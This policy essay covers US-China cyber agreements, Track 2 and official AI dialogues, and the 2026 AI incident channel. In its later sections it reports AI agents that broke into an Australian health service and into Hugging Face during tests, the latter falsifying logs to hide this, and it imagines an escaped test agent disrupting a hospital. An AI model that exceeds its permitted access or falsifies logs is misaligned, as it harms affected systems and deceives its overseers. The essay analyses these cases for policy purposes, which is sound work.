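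The hackers may simply have become harder to detect. A count of known intrusions misses the unknown ones, and FireEye's falling income doesn't rule this out, because clients don't pay for help with a break-in they haven't noticed. FireEye did see some groups replace tools that security companies had exposed. But part of the activity had visibly moved elsewhere, which greater stealth alone would not explain. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) that one group had apparently ended a series of attacks on the American energy sector and turned to government targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

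Pressure and internal reform together probably account for most of the decline. The agreement contributed less. It let Beijing present a change already under way as a diplomatic concession, and it gave Washington an explicit standard to cite when the theft returned. It may also have prolonged the quiet period, since breaking a president's promise has worse consequences than continuing something he has never discussed. No public data can show how much longer the quiet lasted as a result.

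### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

By the 2020s Washington was more worried about hacking that the 2015 agreement did not cover. Over several years, hackers in a campaign that security researchers called Volt Typhoon broke into computer networks at American ports, water utilities and airports. US officials believe the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a future conflict. In public, China has blamed a criminal group or accused the United States of inventing the story.

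American and Chinese officials discussed the intrusions in Geneva in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The half-day meeting was secret until the Wall Street Journal reported it in April 2025. Nate Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, led a delegation that included officials from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to SOFX's *China Hints at Role in US Cyberattacks During Secret Meeting* (2025). Wang Lei, a cyber official from the Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese side. The Americans also raised Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign against telephone companies that had exposed US officials' calls and messages, according to SC Media.

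Wang reportedly indicated that the infrastructure intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. The Journal, as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, described his remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. A former US official called them "a warning to the US about Taiwan", according to Taiwan News.

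Every public account of the meeting relies on the Journal's report, whose unnamed sources were giving their own interpretation of what Wang said. He may only have been making Beijing's usual complaint about Taiwan in answer to an unwelcome question. The American reading is still plausible, because hidden access to a port deters only those who know about it. If Beijing wanted to discourage Washington from defending Taiwan, a deniable remark in a private meeting was a good way to do it. The channel would then have carried an important message, though a threatening one.

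A new agreement covering infrastructure would be much harder to reach than the 2015 agreement. Stolen pipe designs were worth some money to one Chinese company, and Beijing could give up such thefts to save a state visit. But the ability to shut down American ports could affect the outcome of a war over Taiwan, so a threat of sanctions on a few companies is unlikely to persuade Beijing to give it up.

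The United States would also have to decide what it was willing to give up. A ban on entering each other's networks would end espionage that it values, but a ban only on causing damage would let intruders stay in those networks. The most realistic option may be to put certain civilian systems off limits, beginning with those that hold few secrets. A water utility has little to interest a spy, so a foreign agency that enters its network is probably preparing for sabotage. A telephone company is a harder case, because the same access could be used to listen to calls or to cut them off.

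Any such rule would still depend on judging what an intruder intended and who sent it, which is harder if the intruder is an AI agent that broke into a real system without anyone telling it to.

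## The first AI talks, from expert dialogues in 2019 to Geneva in 2024

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By then, experts from both countries had spent more than four years discussing, among other things, how an AI weapon could start an unintended crisis. The official talks lasted one day, and two years passed before the governments agreed to hold more.

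### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The philanthropic Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation funded it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met quietly in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. They held their twelfth round in Munich in February 2025.

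Several of the Americans had worked in government. Colin Kahl, who led their team by then, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Joe Biden (Brookings (2025)). The Chinese team included Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS.

Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Brookings published a list of what the two teams had agreed on. They agreed that AI weapons should follow the laws of war, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that these weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement on nuclear weapons is fairly specific, but the one on oversight leaves open the hard question of what counts as appropriate.

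The teams also found that they needed to define their terms. Each team wrote its own glossary, although China Daily reported that Kahl described the result as a shared one. When they discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they compared what their own governments had published instead of looking for compromise definitions. The American glossary came out in August 2024. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk at the twelfth round and each defined nine of them.

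Brookings (2024) published the American entries, which show what kind of misunderstanding the teams had in mind. The American team defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. "Meaningful human control" requires operators who make conscious decisions, know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have trained on a properly tested system. The team defined "strategic stability" as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to start using military force. Participants in the nuclear dialogue had needed years to discover that they meant different things by that phrase. The glossary lets Chinese readers see the American meaning at once, but it is unofficial, and neither government has to use its terms.

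### Scenario exercises

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes similar work in a Track 2 series that met in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks. This series may be separate from the Brookings one, but the article doesn't name the institutions behind it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, took part and spoke on the record, while a former senior US official spoke anonymously.

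According to the former official, the Chinese participants at first wanted to agree on broad principles. The Americans answered with exercises about invented countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one exercise, a weapon hits an aircraft and kills the other country's pilot. The country that fired it says the algorithm made a mistake and nobody meant to attack.

The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this claim during a period of high tension. It would be credible only if the government making it had already shown how it tested its weapons and what safety standards it used. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realised they would have to discuss details.

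The group then worked on standards for testing military AI, including what should happen after an accident. Because neither country is likely to let the other investigate its armed forces, the draft covered how a country could investigate its own accident in a way the other would trust, and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault. The Americans hoped to finalise the draft in Thailand.

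Some of the discussion went badly. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough. The Americans objected to a one-in-four chance of an accident, and he asked whether the loss would be "one dead American". He may have been joking. Shanahan recalled that the two sides had also misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions.

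### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve more computer scientists than security experts, and include people from Western countries besides the United States. The participants worry mainly about AI systems that escape human control or help someone cause mass deaths. They first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and then in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI, ran the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI.

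Twenty-four people signed the Beijing statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and some British government officials also signed.

The statement lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
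- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

These red lines are easier to state than to apply. For example, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* counts building a new system of similar or greater ability as a form of copying. Developers would therefore need to decide how much of the building a model may do and what counts as human approval.

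In Venice in September 2024, the group proposed that national AI safety authorities sign agreements to prepare for emergencies, under which they would introduce model registration (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for research into ways of checking safety claims independently. A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

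### Did the experts influence their governments?

A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 talks, AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 summit between Biden and Xi Jinping. The participant thought officials needed to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they recommended it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant had an interest in claiming credit. Both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain that month, so they had other reasons to take up the subject.

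The match is closer on nuclear weapons, where the experts' wording resembles what Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, though that doesn't show that the presidents took it from them. Any influence of the red lines is even harder to trace. Chinese government officials attended the Beijing meeting, which Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described as a sign of tacit official endorsement. But neither government mentioned red lines in its public account of the Geneva talks two months later.

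A common complaint about Track 2 is that the Chinese participants only repeat official positions, and the Chinese experts in DefenseScoop's account did have to be persuaded to discuss more than principles. But a participant who stays close to the official position may also be one whom officials listen to. The former US official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and was content with that. The Americans wanted Beijing to know what they thought, and an intelligence report would deliver their views faster.

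People also complain that the Americans in these meetings have no influence. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in its dialogue, said he had met this scepticism both in government and since leaving it. His colleague R. David Edelman, also a former official, replied in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders to explore ideas. Governments can adopt the ideas they like and deny any connection with the rest. Former officials can also brief their old colleagues. The American team met Pentagon staff before going to Thailand and planned to do so again afterwards.

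Experts in unofficial talks cannot commit a government to anything. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, values these talks but sees "no substitute" for direct contact between governments (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that official talks matter on the Chinese side because they show that the leadership has approved the subject.

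### From the Woodside summit to Geneva

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that experts from the two governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.

Sullivan and Wang Yi had met four times between May 2023 and the summer of 2024, and Sullivan credited the early meetings with helping to make the summit productive. He came away believing that Xi and Wang were convinced, at least in principle, that such a serious technology required some cooperation. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

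While Beijing prepared to discuss AI safety with Washington, the United States was openly trying to limit Chinese AI by restricting China's access to the advanced computer chips needed to train and run AI models. It had introduced the controls in October 2022 and updated them a year later. Around the time he met Wang in Bangkok in January 2024, Sullivan said that the world could expect more restrictions, according to South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

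On 13 May, the two governments announced the Geneva meeting in slightly different terms. The White House (2024) said it would be about AI risk and safety. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides had agreed to discuss the technology's risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024). The last item was broad enough to include the chip controls.

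### Seven hours in a hotel

The talks lasted seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

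The US Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, also sent officials. China's delegation included the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. Neither government listed its defence ministry, but they may still have discussed military AI, since The Japan Times reports that both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

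Each government published its own summary instead of a joint statement. The table compares the White House (2024) version with the Chinese one, which CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) carries in English.

| Subject | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Topics | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other issues of concern |
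| Aims for AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems that help all countries develop | Technology that puts people first and is beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Continue to build global consensus | The United Nations as the main channel for a global framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Both sides remain committed to what the presidents agreed |

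The two summaries agree on little except that AI has risks and benefits. PBS noted that the White House did not say what misuse it meant. The Chinese complaint was clearer, since Beijing had often attacked the chip controls before. The White House favoured consensus on international rules but did not say in which forum countries should reach it. Beijing wants the United Nations to lead because China has a full say there. Other governments left China out when they launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November.

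Neither summary gave a date for a second meeting.

### Diplomats and technical staff

Four people who attended the talks gave a more vivid account two years later in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes and wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The Chinese officials treated this as an academic problem, then turned the conversation to export controls.

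Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes this to the makeup of the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the chip controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, make the same point and add that the mismatch pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

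The published lists of participants suggest a less clear contrast between the delegations. Chhabra and Center were policy officials who specialised in technology, and an August 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate described their selection as a sign that Washington wanted to discuss concrete, manageable risks. China's delegation included officials from agencies that deal with AI every day. The heads of delegation differed more than their teams did. Yang's department handles overall relations with the United States, and from that perspective the chip controls were the most important AI issue between the two countries. A Chinese delegation led by the Cyberspace Administration might have had more to say about how to test a model.

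The two sides would still have disagreed if their teams had been better matched. Sullivan believes that Beijing naturally suspects "a trap" when Washington proposes limiting any technology, and the chip controls gave it a reason to. He also thinks that the Chinese government was less interested in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. China was concentrating on using AI in its industries, so warnings about runaway systems seemed remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested as it claimed. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that some complain of having too little computing power to catch up.

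Whichever of them is right, each delegation asked for something the other could not give. Washington did not intend to trade chips for safety commitments, a deal that Singer says it rejected in 2024 and should reject again. Yang could have spoken freely about extreme risks only if China's leaders had already decided the country's position on them.

### Why there was no second round

The two governments were still working towards another meeting that summer. After 14 hours of talks in Beijing in late August, Sullivan said that they had covered progress towards "another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House (2024)). Beijing had suspended the nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan six weeks earlier, but that dispute had apparently not affected the AI talks.

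The two sides continued to argue over chips on the same visit. Sullivan defended the American policy of strict controls on a small number of technologies. He called the exchange vigorous and said they had not agreed on some points.

The Biden administration then ran out of time. The presidential election was in November, and the Americans were still negotiating the nuclear statement, which took more than a year. Sullivan said Beijing was in less of a hurry. After Donald Trump won, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, but found them much more relaxed about AI and not "particularly interested".

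Most of this account comes from Sullivan, who was responsible for the policy and might prefer to blame Beijing's slowness and his successors. Chinese officials may have had their own reason to wait, since they had little to gain from starting a long process with an administration that might be gone in five months. They told Sullivan in August that elections and transitions are sensitive periods.

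The unofficial dialogues continued during the gap. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich a few weeks after Trump took office, and the scientists met in Shanghai that summer. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, according to AI Safety in China. Trump's officials changed their minds only that spring, after Anthropic released Mythos, and none of the accounts credits the experts with that change.

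### A failed meeting or a first contact

Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they might achieve. The different announcements of 13 May support his account. Singer also considers the meeting a failure because it produced no meaningful progress.

Sullivan concedes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results but thinks that holding it at all was an important step. He says the two sides identified risks that needed more work, though neither government's summary lists any. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the lack of decisions surprised nobody and that both governments were satisfied. Helen Toner, a specialist at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, said at the time that the talks would be a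 success if they continued (quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*).

By that test Geneva failed, because the talks stopped for two years and resumed only in response to an alarming new model. The meeting also cannot be credited with starting work on the nuclear statement. If those negotiations took more than a year, they were under way before November 2023, six months before the Geneva meeting.

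The meeting was of some use to the Americans, who learned how little weight Beijing then gave to extreme risks and how quickly it would raise export controls. Hass's point is that they might have learned both more easily by comparing agendas in advance. But in a first meeting on a new subject, each side was always likely to spend most of the time stating its position, and the American and Chinese experts had needed several rounds to get past that. The more serious failure was that the two governments did not hold a second meeting while the officials who had been in Geneva were still in their jobs.

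### The case for resuming in July 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official AI talks. That July, several former American officials argued that the talks were worth restarting, and none of them based their argument on trust.

Hass wanted the two governments to agree on the agenda and their expectations before meeting. He thought AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were the most pressing subject. He also warned against judging the talks by a single session, because in seven years of the Brookings dialogue some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing and others had brought sudden progress.

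Edelman argued that both countries fear what terrorists or criminals could do with AI, and said that Chinese contacts had raised biological weapons in particular. He doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive. He thought it important that officials in Beijing now say the technology is moving too fast for their government to keep up, a complaint he had heard in Washington for 15 or 20 years.

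Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, was blunter at the event Chow covered. She called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" and talked about learning how to exploit China's weaknesses. A Chinese official who read that would have had another reason to suspect a trap.

Remler had been more guarded in May, when he said Washington needed "clear-eyed expectations" based on its own interests. MacCarthy and Schonander proposed that specialists from the two governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without negotiating and with export controls off the agenda. They also worried about a repeat of the 2024 mismatch, because of a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee with far more authority than Yang Tao but no technical knowledge. Beijing instead chose He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with the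 United States.

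## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

In September 2026, He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prepared an agreement on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warnings of serious AI incidents. The two presidents approved it a few days later. By early December the two governments had not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would receive a warning. It was also unclear whether the dialogue had met a second time.

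### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Beijing summit in May led only to a decision to restart official talks, and the first exchange took place four months later. On Sunday 20 September, a few days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Sources had told Axios that the talks would last several hours and cover AI, trade and rare earths, the metals China supplies for magnets and electronics. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which relayed the Axios story, added that Bessent expected to discuss open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers.

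*China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has one short sentence on AI after a longer account of the trade talks. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line for AI incidents, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and US to hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). He said they hoped to begin discussing protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and hostile non-state groups.

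The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on Friday 25 September. Berkowitz reported the American version. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
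| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warning line | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" |

The US and Chinese summaries of the 2026 agreement match almost line by line, whereas their summaries of the 2024 Geneva meeting had little in common. The 2026 summaries differ on the name mostly because Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence", which his officials use for all AI. The term could cause trouble if someone later read it literally and argued that the agreement did not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

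China still wants the United Nations to lead on global AI rules. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this but said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through the dialogue "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models. According to Sputnik, he said the two governments were still setting up the warning channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September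 agreement does not mention testing or human control. Those topics may therefore be on the American agenda only.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement.

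Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports these remarks but does not explain what the guardrails are. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. None of the reports of the Shenzhen meeting describes a new step on the incident channel.

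### Did the November round take place?

The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in November that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for the 27th. It said their teams had been meeting online and in person to settle the agenda, the topics and who would attend. UDN gave no source for the date. On 17 November, EconoTimes wrote that the two governments had not announced a separate date. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin, in a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri, said only that the next dialogue was set for November.

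English and Chinese news coverage up to 4 December appears to contain no report that the round took place, which is some evidence that it didn't happen on 27 November. China's Commerce Ministry announced the September exchange within four days. American and Chinese officials held their first farm talks under a new trade body on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry published a summary the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If the ministry had handled an AI meeting on 27 November the same way, it would have published a statement by the beginning of December.

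The two governments may instead have counted Shenzhen as the November exchange. After the New York talks, Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about incidents. Before the summit, VOA also expected the next round to take place around or during the APEC gathering there. If Shenzhen was the exchange, it probably consisted of side conversations at a summit mainly about trade and nuclear weapons. A secret meeting like the one on hacking in December 2024 is also possible, but Bessent had talked publicly about the AI dialogue for weeks and would have had little reason to hide it.

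A postponement or a quick discussion in Shenzhen therefore looks more likely than a full round that went unreported. Experts who spoke to VOA had expected little from November. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Others would have counted an exchange of information about recent incidents as progress, but neither government has reported one.

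Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He pointed out that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings was more hopeful, saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. Chan still considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely.

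### What counts as an incident

Two break-ins in the summer of 2026 are the kind of event the channel is for. In June, while OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing a model, the model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

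In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reuters, as relayed by VOA, reported that this happened during a safety exercise and that the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. No public account links China to either break-in, so neither would have tested the channel. But an agent that could enter an Australian government service during a test could have entered a Chinese one.

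The September agreement does not define "incident". VOA asked several experts what should trigger a warning, and their answers would result in quite different channels.

| Possible trigger | Suggested by | Would it cover an agent that entered a hospital's network but broke nothing? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | Yes | Many warnings, some of them trivial |
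| Serious physical or economic harm | Kyle Chan, Brookings | No | The warning comes when the victim may already suspect an attack |
| An accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research | Melanie Sisson, Brookings | Yes, if it happened in research | Companies must admit to failed tests that harmed nobody |
| A deliberate attack using AI | Melanie Sisson, Brookings | Only if someone had ordered it | No government will report its own operations |

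Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply, because officials can usually establish that an agent entered a network without permission before they know how much damage it did. It would also cover the case in which a warning is most useful, when the other government has found an intruder but doesn't yet know its purpose. But if agents often enter networks without permission, officials in both capitals could receive so many notices that they stop reading them carefully. Limiting the trigger to hospitals, power grids, government networks and similar systems would help, though each side would then have to tell the other which systems it considers sensitive.

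A channel for deliberate attacks could cover only those by criminals or terrorists, since neither government will announce that it has begun using AI agents to spy. The 2015 agreement on commercial theft also did not cover espionage, and the AI channel will probably have to leave it out too. In comments to AFP, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a market crash or the theft of a model would count. The theft of a model would be the more awkward case because the government receiving the warning might be the obvious suspect.

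Another problem is deciding which government should give the warning. EconoTimes describes Bessent's plan as a way for either government to report serious incidents involving its own models. That works for a closed model, because the developer runs it and can check what it did. But a criminal in a third country can download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it against an American bank, and the Chinese developer might learn of the attack only from news reports. Bessent says that Chinese models are behind the AI-based attacks now taking place, so Washington may expect Beijing to warn it about uses that nobody in China can see.

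### Staff, speed and secrets

Public statements do not say who would staff the channel. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical people, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulatory body. Bessent and He Lifeng can lead a dialogue, but the channel also needs people who can do technical work such as reading log files and comparing server addresses. Those people would need quick access to officials who can make decisions, because they cannot reassure a foreign government on their own authority. Sisson said that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly.

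Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings without giving a deadline. A deadline's starting point would matter as much as its length. If the deadline ran from when an agent broke in, a government could miss it before anyone in the country knew about the incident. If it ran from when the company confirmed its agent was responsible, the company would have a reason to delay confirming it. The two governments could get around this by first giving notice only that a company suspects its agent, and sending details later. They would then have to accept that some first notices would be wrong.

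Both governments will also want to withhold some information. Suppose an agent entered a network through a flaw in widely used software that nobody else knew about. If an American official described the flaw, Chinese hospitals could fix it, but Chinese intelligence could use it to break into American hospitals. The official might not want to reveal how capable the model was either. Chinese officials would hesitate to say how they had detected the agent or what it had reached. Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with technical details that reveal little, but that even this might be hard with so much distrust.

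The September texts also do not specify what a government should do after it receives a warning. It could promise not to retaliate or publicly accuse the other side while the two investigated together, but neither text includes such a provision. A company or government would want to know how the recipient would respond before deciding whether to send a warning.

### AI inside the trade talks

A senior American official told Axios that Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer already handle most business with China, so it made sense for the Treasury to lead on AI. According to Guancha, Bessent is seen as fairly pragmatic, and companies and critical infrastructure operators trust him. He helped calm a dispute between the White House and Anthropic over the Pentagon. His ties to companies would be useful in an incident, because the first report would have to come from a company.

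The trade talks are also frequent and include officials with authority. The New York session was the eighth round, according to Global Times, and He Lifeng far outranks the diplomat who led China's delegation in Geneva. The two countries are building permanent bodies around these talks, including the Board of Trade, which is to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and already has a working group on agriculture. The AI dialogue has no publicly described equivalent, though it could acquire one in the same way.

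The disadvantage is that He Lifeng and Bessent also argue about chips, tariffs and sanctions, and some of the US restrictions are meant to hold back China's AI industry. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The steps cover chips in data centres outside China, because Washington wants to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced American chips that they cannot buy. Bessent said on 20 November that "the remote access has been curtailed".

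China's Commerce Ministry attacked these rules on 1 December as an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. It also complained that the Treasury had, without any factual basis, sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent was leading talks with China on AI safety when his department imposed those sanctions. Beijing is unlikely to ignore that, even if it thinks the talks are worth having.

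The tariff truce that Trump and Xi agreed on in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 adds a deadline. It was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and in September Bessent would not say on CNBC that the two sides had agreed to extend it. It now ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia, which cites the Financial Times. Washington accuses Beijing of breaking a promise to make rare earths easier for American companies to obtain. In late November the United States also proposed new duties of up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods, according to *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (The Standard, 2026).

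If the truce collapses, Beijing might stop the AI dialogue in protest, as it has stopped other talks over smaller disputes. But the link to trade could also protect the dialogue. Beijing wants tariff relief and has reasons to keep He Lifeng and Bessent talking, whereas it could suspend a separate AI meeting without giving up anything else. Xi still discussed AI with Trump three days after the 16 November chip measures. Bessent said the presidents also did not discuss spying allegations involving the former head of Nvidia, the American company that makes the most sought-after AI chips. These signs are encouraging, but both governments badly wanted the Shenzhen summit to go well and may be less patient in January.

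Beijing could also offer closer cooperation on AI safety if Washington relaxes its chip controls. American officials refused to consider such a trade in 2024, and Bessent insists that safety has "nothing to do with competition". But the same two men are responsible for both subjects, so the issue may keep coming up.

The incident channel needs more protection from trade disputes than the dialogue does. The dialogue can miss a meeting without much harm, but the channel has to work whenever an AI agent escapes human control, even in the middle of a tariff dispute. It would be safer for the two governments to run the channel from technical offices with standing instructions to send and acknowledge warnings regardless of how trade talks are going. Trump and Xi could agree to this when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, although nothing public suggests that it is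 on their agenda.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Chan's example of an incident worth reporting was an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing a new agent's hacking ability on a network that is meant to be sealed, but the agent gets onto the internet and into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. It alters some settings, the records system stops working, and doctors postpone operations.

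People at the hospital would notice at once, but the July break-in suggests that the company might not. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates that attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The table applies the same delays to the hospital case.

| Days after the attack ended | Hugging Face | Hospital in Chengdu |
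|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents stop on 13 July | Agent stops, records system is down |
| 3 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Chinese officials know that someone hacked the hospital |
| 7 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | American company finds that its agent was probably responsible |
| 7 or later | | US government can learn of it and warn Beijing |

For at least four days, Chinese investigators would have no explanation for the damage to the hospital. If they traced the intruder to American servers, they might well suspect American intelligence. Washington could not correct them because it would know less than they did. If Beijing used the channel to ask whether an American agent was responsible, an honest US official would have to say he did not know. The question would still help, because the US government could then ask each of the large AI companies to check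 its tests. The public descriptions of the channel mention only warnings from the country whose model went wrong, but a way for the affected country to ask questions might be just as useful.

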